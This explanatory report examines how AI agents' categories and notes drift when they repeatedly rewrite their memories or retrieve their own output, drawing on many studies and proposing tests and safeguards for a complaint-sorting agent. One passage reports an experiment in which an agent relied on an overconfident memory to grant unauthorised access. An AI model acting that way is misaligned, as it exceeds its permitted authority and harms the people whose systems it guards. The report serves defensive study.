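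Let $s$ be the share of complaints that fit both readings and $\varepsilon$ the error rate of the labels. For one label per round, and as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the prior probability of the less favoured reading, the long-run probability of the favoured one is

$$\frac{s + (1-s)\,\varepsilon}{s + 2(1-s)\,\varepsilon}.$$

This formula does not include the prior, so a prior of 0.51 would lead to the same 0.86 as a prior of 0.7. A preference too weak to notice in any single answer can therefore dominate a chain. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change, describes it as a known result that chains amplify weak biases. It adds that when learners with different biases share a chain, the stronger bias tends to dominate.

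The formula also suggests why the complaint agent's category narrows. The clear examples in its notes are mostly injuries, which fit both readings. If nine in ten examples fit both, a version with the risk reading is followed by one with the injury reading 92% of the time. Choosing the clearest examples makes each page easy to read, but it also means that the prior almost entirely determines which reading the next version has.

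These predictions assume that each version receives only the previous version's output. That is a fair description of plain repeated rephrasing, which *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also models with no memory beyond the current text. Keeping a sentence in the input every round changes the end point. If the unedited first line of the agent's notes counted for as much as one "safety" label on a borderline complaint, a chain of sampling versions would end at 0.37 for the injury reading instead of 0.70. This would require the agent to give the line that much weight even alongside a page of burns, cuts and shocks.

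### Summaries of summaries

The theory predicts that repeatedly summarised text will come to resemble what the model would write if given only the topic and the instructions. The text loses details that the model would not produce from those alone, and it can gain details that the model would produce, even if no source contained them. Summaries of quite different originals become alike, though this takes longer with a faithful summariser. An operator can therefore preview the end of the chain without running it, by applying the summarising prompt many times to a page with only a heading.

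Experiments with people support the general pattern. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes one in which each participant learned a mathematical relationship from the previous participant's answers. Whatever relationship the first participant saw, the answers moved towards preferred forms, such as a rising straight line, as they passed from person to person.

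Two other experiments dealt with categories directly. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes a chain in which each participant inferred a rule for membership from a few examples, and that rule generated the examples for the next participant. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* describes similar chains that passed on whole systems of colour terms, which moved towards patterns common across human languages. In these experiments the category boundaries themselves shifted. An auditor of the complaint agent needs to know about such shifts, but most experiments with language models have measured something else.

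### Whether language models sample

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 chains of questions, using each answer to generate the next question. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each kind of question. The answers stopped changing systematically after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the quantity being predicted, and the resulting distributions resembled those from experiments with people.

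When GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and predicted the next hundred, the chains ended with coins that nearly always landed heads or nearly always tails. Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that this need not reflect the model's prior belief about coins. If the model just repeats the share of heads it saw, neutral drift carries the chain to no heads or all heads, where it gets stuck. A chain that starts with three heads in ten then ends at all heads 30% of the time.

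The test is to vary the starting point and compare where the chains end. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini's end point depended on the start, as it would if the model repeated what it saw. Two Claude models and a Llama model each reached the same distribution from every start, and the Claude models' distributions were centred on fair coins. On the lifespan task, no model's end point depended on the start. The temperature was 1 throughout, so a model can act almost deterministically on one task and sample on another under the same settings.

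The test can rule out sampling from a prior but can't confirm it. In the two-reading example, versions that pick the likeliest reading also reach results that don't depend on the starting point, but those results are 0.50 or 0.86 instead of 0.70. An operator should compare the end of the chain with what the model produces without a starting text before treating either as the prior.

### Telephone games with language models

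In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic version with language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and several Llama and Mistral models, with one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each output became the next input for 50 rounds. They repeated each combination of text, model and instruction five times, producing 1,800 chains.

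They tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each combination of model and instruction, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value $x_{50}$ from its value $x_0$ in the original text:

$$x_{50} = I + m\,x_0, \qquad \text{end point} = \frac{I}{1-m}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-m.$$

A slope $m$ of 1 means the chains fully preserve the differences between the originals, while a slope of 0 means they all reach the same value wherever they start.

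Toxicity was pulled most strongly toward a common level, quickly falling almost to zero. Looser instructions had a stronger pull, with "continue" erasing more of the original than "take inspiration", and "rephrase" erasing the least. Results from a single round could be misleading. Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one round of "take inspiration", but Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic after nine. Reading difficulty could stay about the same after one rewrite and then change greatly over many.

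These properties of the text can all change while every case stays in the right category, but they matter when the system learns the category from rewritten examples. For example, if a moderation tool keeps paraphrased examples of abusive posts and the paraphrases become polite, the tool may start to treat polite disagreement as abuse, or it may stop recognising real abuse. The experiment doesn't show which. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini showed weaker attraction than several of the other models, so newer models may preserve text better.

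More recently, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models preserve the certainty of a claim when they rewrite it, using 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Most of the five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round.

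Certainty often decides which category a case belongs in. A system that sorts reports into "suspected" and "confirmed" would move cases into "confirmed" by paraphrasing them before sorting them. In the company's case, "the cover may be loose" could become "the cover is loose". That would widen the category, whereas collecting clear examples narrows it. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Belem and colleagues used another model as the judge, and people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain. However, the judge matched the average human view better than a typical individual did.

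They also found that always choosing the most likely next word made the distortion worse, mainly by raising certainty further. An operator who lowers the temperature to get more consistent notes may therefore get notes that are consistently worded with too much certainty. Prompting the model to be careful reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

Instructions matter in longer chains too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeated another group's telephone experiment, in which 15 agents passed on a message "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the message's similarity to the original fell significantly faster. They found no significant difference between agents without the phrase and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, though the result was close to significant ($p = 0.079$). They measured only overall similarity of meaning, which would barely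 change if "risk of injury" became "injury".

In the two-reading example, an instruction that raised the accuracy of labels from 80% to 95% would delay the move to the prior by several rounds but wouldn't change the end point. Even small losses compound, so if each relay keeps 98% of the facts, only 36% remain after 50 relays. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) notes that results from a single exchange don't carry over to relays, because the accuracy of each copy matters most there. A person who reads only the latest version may not notice the loss. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had people read either original content or the content after 100 rounds of AI rewriting, and warns that readers may miss the changes or even prefer them.

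### When a model retrieves its own pages

A search assistant usually sees several documents at once, and in most systems other people wrote some of them. One might expect the originals to hold the answers in place. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested this with 1,019 questions and 1,528 simulated runs, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

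The simulations began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from the current pages, then expanded one or more answers into online articles. It was instructed not to change the answer, and the articles became pages for later rounds. In "Replace All", the articles replaced every page at once. In "Replace One", one article replaced one original page per round. In "Search", each article joined a pool that still held all the originals, and a search tool chose which passages the model saw.

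Druck and Smith counted a question comparing named things, such as the best streamers on the video site Twitch, as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same set. They counted a question about general advice as collapsed when every pair of answers they sampled contained the same advice. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed for GPT-5.2 Chat before the model received any of its own pages and at the end.

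| Simulation | Rounds | Comparisons, start → end | Advice, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | 20 | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | 30 | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Across all models and simulations, 79.6% of runs ended in collapse. In a control with no model-written pages, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling. Collapse also started quickly. After one model-written page replaced an original, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when the model had written every page.

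One reason is that the model relied heavily on its own pages. In the second round of Replace One, the citation rate was 38.9% for the model's own pages, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated, and 7.4% for those it classified as human-written. Because the model's pages also answered the question more directly, Druck and Smith repeated the comparison using only pages that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The rate was still 38.2% for the model's own pages, against 13.3% for the originals. The experiment can't show whether the model favoured its own pages because of their style or because they agreed with what it would have concluded anyway.

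Another reason is that items common in the pages were even more common in the answers. Once about five of ten pages mentioned something, nearly every answer did. Each round therefore pushed common items closer to appearing in every answer and let rare ones disappear.

Which items survived depended partly on chance. In nine runs of the question about Twitch streamers, a different set survived each time. Items that few of the first answers mentioned usually dropped out, but 7% to 10% of those that appeared in every first answer were also gone by the end. In one run, a streamer named in half of the first answers appeared in all of the final ones, while another named in most of the first answers disappeared. The runs tended to settle on one answer, as small batches do under neutral drift, but much faster. A chain of sampling learners would instead keep switching between answers, giving each one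 in proportion to its prior probability.

Of the language-model experiments described here, this one is the most informative about categories, because it recorded which people the model counted among "the best streamers". In every collapsed run, the category became sharper and its membership changed. But there is no correct list of the best streamers, so nobody can say whether the final list was worse than the first. The company's help assistant could be checked against a correct answer if it were asked "Which faults count as a safety hazard?" If it published its answers, battery covers would be at risk of dropping out of the category as soon as only two answers in ten mentioned them. The advice questions are less informative because they were used to measure only how varied the answers are.

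No new human content arrives during a simulation, so even in Search the originals become a shrinking share of the pool. On the real web, people keep publishing, which could slow or prevent collapse. Druck and Smith don't claim that the effect has already occurred in commercial systems, which may have defences they can't see. Their control added no pages at all. A stronger control would add the same number of articles by other writers or other models, to show whether authorship matters as much as repetition does. In the largest set of runs, Druck and Smith stopped a run after four rounds in which every sampled pair of answers matched, so it had no chance to recover.

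Both authors work at Graphite Growth, a marketing firm that has a tool for tracking AI prompts and a commercial interest in which brands AI systems mention. They have published their raw data, so others can check the figures.

Some of these findings suggest precautions. Collapse was somewhat less likely when the first answer to a question was longer and named more items, and when the system retrieved smaller passages. A company could also keep articles written by its assistant out of the index. AI-written articles are difficult to detect on the open web, but a company knows which ones its own assistant wrote.

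### A short chain test

An operator can measure these effects on a copy of the system in a few days. For the complaint agent, the test needs a reference set of complaints that safety staff have labelled and that are kept out of every version's notes. The set might contain 20 complaints about injuries, 20 about obvious dangers, 20 about dangers that the reader has to infer, and 60 ordinary ones.

The operator writes two starting pages of notes, one covering the category broadly and the other narrowly, and starts 20 chains from each. Every chain uses the company's real model, prompt and temperature, and every round uses the same fixed batch of complaints, so that changes in the products can't affect the result. After each round, a fresh copy of the agent uses the current page to label the reference set. The operator records the share of each group that the copy labels "safety" and does not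 feed those labels back into the chain.

Ten rounds are a reasonable length because Perez and colleagues used the first ten rounds of their chains to predict round 50 and judged the match good, though only by eye. Their straight-line method also works here. Suppose the agent catches 90% of the inferred dangers at the start with the broad page and an average of 42% after ten rounds, while with the narrow page it goes from 20% to 28%. The slope is $(0.42-0.28)/(0.90-0.20) = 0.2$ and the intercept is $0.28 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.24$, so the end point is $0.24/0.8 = 30\%$. After another ten rounds, chains from the broad page should be at about 32%. The company could then expect to lose most of its inferred dangers even if it started with excellent notes.

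The number of chains limits the slope's precision more than the number of complaints does. If chains from the same start differ by a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 20 chains per start give the slope a standard error of about 0.09. Plotting each chain separately also helps. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the positivity of text from the Llama models split into two clusters, and a straight line would put the end point between them, where there were few texts.

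Three comparisons help to explain the result:

- **Unchanged notes.** Labelling the reference set repeatedly from the same page shows how much the labels vary by chance.
- **Rewrites of the original.** If the agent rewrites the first page afresh every time, instead of rewriting its latest version, any loss comes from a single rewrite. Further loss in the chains comes from repetition. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) separates these two losses in its tests of how agents pass on task knowledge.
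- **A blank page.** Chains that start with only a heading show which category the model supplies by itself.

If chains from both starts and from the blank page all approach the same category, the model's prior is the likely cause, and better starting notes will only delay the drift. If different chains lose different hazards, much of the loss is due to chance, and more examples per round should help. If chains from the broad page stay broad, the rewriting step preserves the category under test conditions. But a test on the frozen batch would not detect drift that depends on the order in which real complaints arrive.

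For a retrieval system, the operator adds the assistant's own articles one at a time to a copy of the collection. The operator also adds equally long articles by staff to a second copy, a comparison that Druck and Smith did not make. After each addition, the assistant answers the same question ten times with each copy, and the operator counts how many answers mention each hazard. If battery covers disappear only from the answers based on the copy with the assistant's own articles, the company has a good reason to keep those articles out of the index.

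## Deciding when an agent should rewrite its own notes

If a chain test shows that an agent's notes drift, the agent can be shown its past cases instead of rewriting its notes, but this soon becomes impractical for the complaint agent. At about 100 tokens each, 1,000 complaints a week add up to 5.2 million tokens a year. Ten weeks of complaints would fill the context window of a model that accepts a million tokens, and the model would have to reread the whole archive for every new complaint. A page of notes is much shorter, and a lesson from a complaint about a kettle may also apply to a toaster that the company hasn't sold yet.

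Agents therefore consolidate, rewriting past cases and earlier notes into shorter, more general notes. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, describes systems that do this in advance, so that one rewrite can be reused for many later questions.

### What happens in one update

In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web page about the experiments below, Zhang divides an update into three steps. The model reads its current notes and a new episode, generates a new note, and stores that note as fact for the next update to build on. The second step matters most because the model writes plausible text based on what it read instead of copying it, and surprising details are the most likely to drop out. Over many updates, this pulls the notes towards the model's prior.

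The prompts from those experiments show how easily a note can disappear. In one version, the model returns a complete replacement for its notes, and the system deletes any old note that the reply doesn't mention. In one example, the only existing note explained a puzzle with two grids side by side. After solving two puzzles about shapes inside a frame, the model wrote two good notes about frames but didn't mention the old note, so the system deleted it. The two solved puzzles also left the buffer of past cases, so the new notes were the only record of them.

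Omission is the most common error even in a system designed to prevent it. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a model to consolidate memory more reliably by verifying its individual updates. An AI judge still found major omissions in 8.08% of the model's updates, distorted facts in 0.14%, and invented facts in 0.01%. If each of the complaint agent's weekly updates had the same independent chance of a major omission, the chance of at least one in 12 weeks would be about 64%.

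### Worse results on puzzles the model had solved

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated consolidation. Much of it uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers built their puzzles from six families and seven operations. A family determines which shapes count, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame. An operation determines what happens to those shapes, such as a change of colour. These experiments are unusually relevant to category drift because a family is a category in the sense used here.

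The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. They showed the model these puzzles one at a time, together with correct solutions, and had it update its notes after each. After ten passes through the set, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles when it used its notes. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate.)

The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model got right, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They then ran a better test, with ten complete runs on all 33 puzzles that the model solved without notes at least half the time.

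| Notes | Average share solved | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since the researchers didn't use either result to choose the puzzles. Nine more passes over the same correct solutions lowered the model's score by almost 17 points.

The first two rows show how an average can hide changes on individual puzzles. After one pass, the average had barely changed, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles and must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The notes had made it more reliable on some puzzles but unable to solve others.

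Starting with good notes doesn't prevent the decline. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote ten general notes from 768 successful episodes, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then updated them 200 times. A third model completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original notes. With the final notes it completed 22, slightly more than the 19 it completed without notes. By then, 21 of the 38 notes began with advice to light the target with a desk lamp, which is relevant to only 8 of the 48 tasks. A company that has a strong model write its notes and a cheaper one maintain them is taking the same risk.

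### Whether stronger models avoid the decline

In another experiment, Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four leading models freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No notes | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

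All four improved at first and then declined, with their best scores between steps 32 and 128. Some decline is expected by chance, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one, and each puzzle is worth two points. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with its notes than without them. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended ten points below their scores without notes, even though an operator who tested either memory only in its early stages would have approved it.

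The researchers also ruled out long prompts as the main cause, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. With notes from the tenth pass, a prompt found by automatic search raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, mainly by telling the solver to treat the notes as tentative hints and to trust the examples in front of it. Any agent could easily take this precaution, but it reduces the influence of the notes without repairing them.

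### Which part of an update does the damage

An update can lose information when the first summary of a case leaves something out, when old notes bias new ones, or when editing a note destroys what was in it. To separate these effects, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what the model could read or do during each update. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

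| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite notes in place | 43.2% |
| Only add notes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records, with no notes | 76.6% |

Without notes or records, accuracy was 38.6%. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, no more than the typical variation between runs of the rewriting condition. Hiding the earlier notes raised it by another 20. The table therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. The paper gives no measure of variation for the three middle rows, so their exact order is uncertain.

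Deletion helps more consistently. In all four comparisons, the model did better when it could add and delete notes than when it could only add them, whether it processed one puzzle or eight at a time and whether or not it had to consolidate at every step. Removing a bad note seems safer than trying to improve it.

Hiding earlier notes helped only when the model updated its notes after every puzzle. With eight puzzles per update, hiding them slightly lowered accuracy, and because the model couldn't see what it had already written, duplicates accumulated until they no longer fitted in the prompt. Old notes can therefore help the model avoid repetition, even if they are a poor source for new ones.

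Notes written without sight of earlier ones scored 70.0%, compared with 76.6% for the raw records. The gap might come from the first summary of each puzzle, but what was lost may have been mostly the program code in the raw records, because records that described the solutions in words scored only 70.4%.

Larger batches also helped. When the model had to consolidate and could rewrite its notes, accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2% with one puzzle per update, 47.8% with eight and 59.0% with 32. A larger batch gives the model more evidence of which cases belong together and reduces the number of rewrites.

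### How rewritten notes change what a category covers

On one puzzle, notes changed the category of shapes a model selected but not what it did with them. After a stream of 250 puzzles from all six families, GPT-5.4's memory held only two notes, both for puzzles where the most common shape matters. The researchers then gave it a puzzle where the largest shape matters. Without notes, the model wrote a program that solved all ten test grids. With notes, it wrote a program that treated the selected shapes in the same way but selected the most common ones. This program solved two of the ten grids.

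Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three ways notes go wrong, each of which changes a category differently. The first is wrong grouping. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged cases from different families. One note about shapes inside a frame gained a step that compared them with shapes outside it and marked their centres, although no family had such a rule. The complaint agent might similarly combine a week's complaints about hot plugs and noisy motors into a note on "electrical faults", which would bring noisy blenders into the safety category. GPT-5.4 could keep the families apart when it chose when to consolidate, but it needed 568 puzzles before its stored examples covered all six families.

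Notes can also lose the conditions under which they apply, which widens the category. GPT-5-mini rewrote a note 50 times while looking at the same puzzle, in which the largest shape changes colour. The instruction in the first version was to "compute a global metric (e.g., max size)". In the last, it was to find "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute". The note no longer mentioned size, so it applied equally well to the tallest shape. Zhang's web page describes this as overfitting, although the wording became more general. The company's notes could change in the same way from "a cover that a small child can open" to "a loose part", and complaints about rattling lids would then be classed as safety complaints.

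This loss was worse when notes covered more kinds of task. On a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks, notes that combined lessons from all earlier tasks ended 203 points behind notes written for the current task alone. An AI judge found that overgeneral notes accumulated about five times as fast in the combined notes. One such note recommended a lighter or an oven for changing the state of a substance, without mentioning that some tasks require freezing it.

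Overfitting narrows the category to the cases the model has already seen. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed simple variations. In the household tasks, one note told the agent to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although tasks of that type can also require putting the object on a shelf or a worktop. The complaint agent's list of burns, cuts and shocks is overfitted in the same way.

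A count of how often a note has proved useful may not protect against these changes. In one ALFWorld memory, a rule began with 28 votes as advice on examining one object with another, such as a lamp, and ended with 99 votes as advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which is true of any task. The system added votes when it edited the rule and never reset them when the meaning changed. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes the opposite fault in an agent memory in practical use, where the merging step silently dropped support counts that a later step needed. The developers now test that merging preserves total support, and if the model fails to cover a lesson, the system copies it across unchanged. These measures prevent lost counts, but a merged note also needs a fresh check that the old cases still support its new wording.

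### When notes are worth having

Consolidation doesn't always do harm. When GPT-5.4 wrote notes from all 19 solved puzzles at once, it still solved 18 of them afterwards, and repeating the process for 50 rounds made no difference. The advantage of writing notes in one pass was smaller over ten repeats, with an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 55.8% for notes updated puzzle by puzzle. This supports consolidating rarely and from the original cases, but it doesn't show that a single pass is harmless.

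In some tests, models also did better with notes than with the available records. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% of tasks with notes from the ACE method and at most 73% with past episodes. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 74% and 70%, though only Qwen's version of ACE used correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B had summarised each past episode once, so the comparison is between unrevised summaries and notes that a model kept developing. In the household tasks, all three models did better with past episodes than with any type of consolidated notes.

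Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed ACE, the method described in *Agentic Context Engineering*, after seeing a model's memory collapse. The model had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and was scoring 66.7% on AppWorld tasks. At the next step it rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. ACE instead stores separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled. A model proposes small additions, ordinary code merges them, and a further step removes near-duplicates. In its developers' tests, ACE beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

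However, small updates are not enough on their own. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran seven memory systems for 400 steps, ACE with GPT-5.4-mini fell 50 points from its best AppWorld score, the largest drop of any system on that test. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell 10 points. ACE may prevent a sudden collapse but still accumulate bad items.

The strongest argument for notes is that records can't accumulate in the prompt forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept this, and add that a growing archive is hard to combine into general skills. A possible compromise is to store only past episodes and their outcomes, and write new guidance when each task arrives. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose this design in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. In their tests, it had a higher overall success rate than the other designs and the lowest average cost of model calls.

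Their work also shows that raw records can preserve errors from an agent's notes. A wrong note influences the agent's actions, those actions become new records, and the records can then lead the agent to write the same wrong note again. For example, if the complaint agent files a battery cover under "other", the stored case keeps that label even if the notes are deleted.

### False notes in a game of Pokémon

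Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this kind of error in an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent kept a list of goals, summarised its progress every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. False statements about the game sometimes entered both the summaries and the goals, and could take a very long time to remove. The report calls this "context poisoning".

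In one part of the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently confused the versions and spent many hours looking for the tea. The mistake came from its training, but an agent that writes such a mistake into its goals has a reason to keep acting on it.

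A second copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns to point out errors. It saw the same context as the player and, according to the report, was one source of such fixations. The company's checker has the same weakness because it reads the same page of notes as the agent. In a second run, the developers told the model to play as if it were new to the game. This seems to have prevented several mistakes, though it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge. These observations come from a few runs without a controlled comparison, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

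### A mild preference and a protected ledger

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of how rewriting can exaggerate a note. A user says that they like mild spicy food. One rewrite records that the user "likes spicy food" and a later one that the user "loves very spicy food", each a plausible summary of the version before it. The agent eventually suggests wings made with ghost peppers.

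The SSGM framework adds two safeguards. Before storing a proposed note, the system checks it against a set of protected core facts and rejects it if it contradicts them. The system also keeps an append-only ledger of the original observations, which the agent can't alter, and periodically corrects its working notes against that ledger.

The contradiction check alone would miss much category drift. "Safety complaints include burns, cuts and shocks" doesn't contradict "a safety complaint is a report of a risk of injury", so the system would accept it even if the agent later treated the list as complete. Comparing the notes with the ledger could reveal that battery covers are missing from the list.

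Suppose each rewrite adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. After $T$ rewrites without correction, the total is at most $T\varepsilon$. If the system corrects its notes every $N$ rewrites and each correction leaves an error of at most $\rho$, then

$$\text{error} \le \rho + N\varepsilon.$$

If each weekly rewrite of an agent's notes can lose 1% of the hazards, up to 52% could be missing after a year. If a correction every four weeks leaves at most 5% missing, no more than 9% would be missing at any time. Weekly corrections would lower that limit only to 6%, so improving the correction would then help more than making it more frequent.

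The result assumes that a correction restores the notes to within a fixed error, however far they had drifted. This is the hardest requirement to meet when another model does the correcting. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a set of design principles and report no experiments. They note that the checks slow the system down and that strict checks could reject a legitimate change, such as a user's new address.

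*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found in experiments that a memory system turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement, which an agent then relied on to grant unauthorised access. The agent responded to the confident wording regardless of its source, so recording where a note came from may not be enough to prevent such errors. The paper recommends that no important decision depend on a single memory.

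### A procedure for the complaint agent

The procedure below starts with the safest option and adds consolidation only where it helps. It assumes that safety staff label a random 200 of each week's 1,000 complaints, and that the company has kept the chain test's reference set out of the agent's notes.

1. Keep the text of every complaint unchanged, along with staff decisions and later injury reports. Store the agent's own label in a separate field, with the version of the notes that it used. Keep the definition of a safety complaint where the agent can read it but not edit it.

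2. Test the agent on the reference set without notes, with about 20 similar complaints that staff have labelled, and with consolidated notes. Compare injuries, obvious dangers and inferred dangers separately. If the notes don't clearly beat the labelled complaints, don't use them. Retrieving 20 complaints adds only about 2,000 tokens to each prompt, however large the archive becomes.

3. If notes do help, consolidate when there is enough new evidence, not every week. Among 200 random complaints, about two will describe dangers that the reader has to infer, so collecting 32 of them takes about 16 weeks. Until then, the agent can use the individual complaints as examples. If a new hazard is urgent, a member of staff should write the note.

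4. Write each note from complaints that staff have labelled, one type of hazard at a time, without showing the model the old notes. Draw them from the random sample, not only from complaints that the agent labelled "safety", so that missed battery covers can return to the notes. Each note should link to its supporting complaints and state when it applies and when it doesn't, as the prompts in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) require.

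5. Compare the new notes with the old ones only after writing them. Remove duplicates, and keep any old note that the new set doesn't cover unless somebody decides to delete it. Replace a faulty note with a new one instead of editing it, and count its supporting complaints from zero.

6. Keep a separate note for each type of hazard, and retrieve only those relevant to a complaint. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, argues that the disruption from an update depends on how often the agent retrieves what has changed. If the agent uses the battery note for 3% of complaints, revising it can change at most 30 of 1,000 labels. Revising a single page that the agent always reads could change all of them. This limit holds only if the revision doesn't alter which notes the agent retrieves, so the company should check that too.

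7. Label the reference set with the old and new notes before switching. Reject the update if any group of hazards gets worse by more than the labels normally vary, and have a person look at any update that suddenly shortens the notes. If results get worse, remove notes one at a time to find the cause. In a simulated online shop, Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised the success rate by deleting a single note that had kept the agent turning to the next page of results. Keep the previous version so that the company can restore it the same day.

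## Telling category drift from a real change in the world

Suppose the company follows this procedure, and in week 30 the agent labels 80 of 1,000 complaints "safety", up from 50 in week 1. The products may have become more dangerous, or the agent's notes may have changed so that it now labels as "safety" complaints it used to file under "other". Asking staff to check a sample doesn't show which happened, because their own standard may have changed since week 1. The company needs to know whether to recall dangerous products or repair the system.

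### The crossed test

The company can separate a change in the complaints from a change in the agent by running the week 1 version of the agent on the week 30 complaints, and the week 30 version on the week 1 complaints. Together with the two counts it already has, this gives four counts, one for each pairing of agent version and complaints.

| Number labelled "safety" | Week 1 complaints | Week 30 complaints |
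|---|---|---|
| Week 1 version | 50 | 60 |
| Week 30 version | 65 | 80 |

Each row holds the agent fixed, so the top row shows that the new complaints add 10. Each column holds the complaints fixed, so the left column shows that the new version adds 15. The other 5 appear only when the new version reads the new complaints:

$$80 - 50 = \underbrace{(60-50)}_{\text{complaints}} + \underbrace{(65-50)}_{\text{agent}} + \underbrace{(80-65-60+50)}_{\text{both together}} = 10 + 15 + 5.$$

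The last term, 5, might come from a new product with a hazard that only the new notes describe. If the company needs a single figure for each cause, it can split the 5 equally between them, which attributes 12.5 of the rise to the complaints and 17.5 to the agent.

The test measures the agent's contribution more precisely because both versions label the same complaints, so only complaints whose labels change add uncertainty. If 20 of the week 1 complaints moved into the category and 5 moved out, the net change of 15 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{20+5} = 5$. The two weeks of complaints are separate samples, so the difference of 10 between them has a standard error of about 10 and could easily be due to chance. With four weeks of complaints from each period, the same proportional rise would be about twice its standard error.

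To run the old version, the company needs a saved copy of everything that affected its labels: the model, the prompt, the notes, any retrieved documents and settings such as temperature. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the company can still compare the old and new notes on the current model, but it can't measure the effect of changing the model. During the test, neither version should be able to write to its notes.

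Each complaint should also get its own session, because a model's judgement can depend on the order in which it reads things. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate a defendant's guilt in six simplified criminal cases and reversed the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence. The order affected both models' ratings, but had a smaller effect on GPT-5.2's. Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably remove the effect.

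A contribution from the agent is not always drift. If the company decided in week 10 to count gas leaks as safety complaints, it should first set aside the labels that this decision explains. The test also can't show which version is right. To determine that, the company needs labels from staff, and it has to check whether those labels have shifted too.

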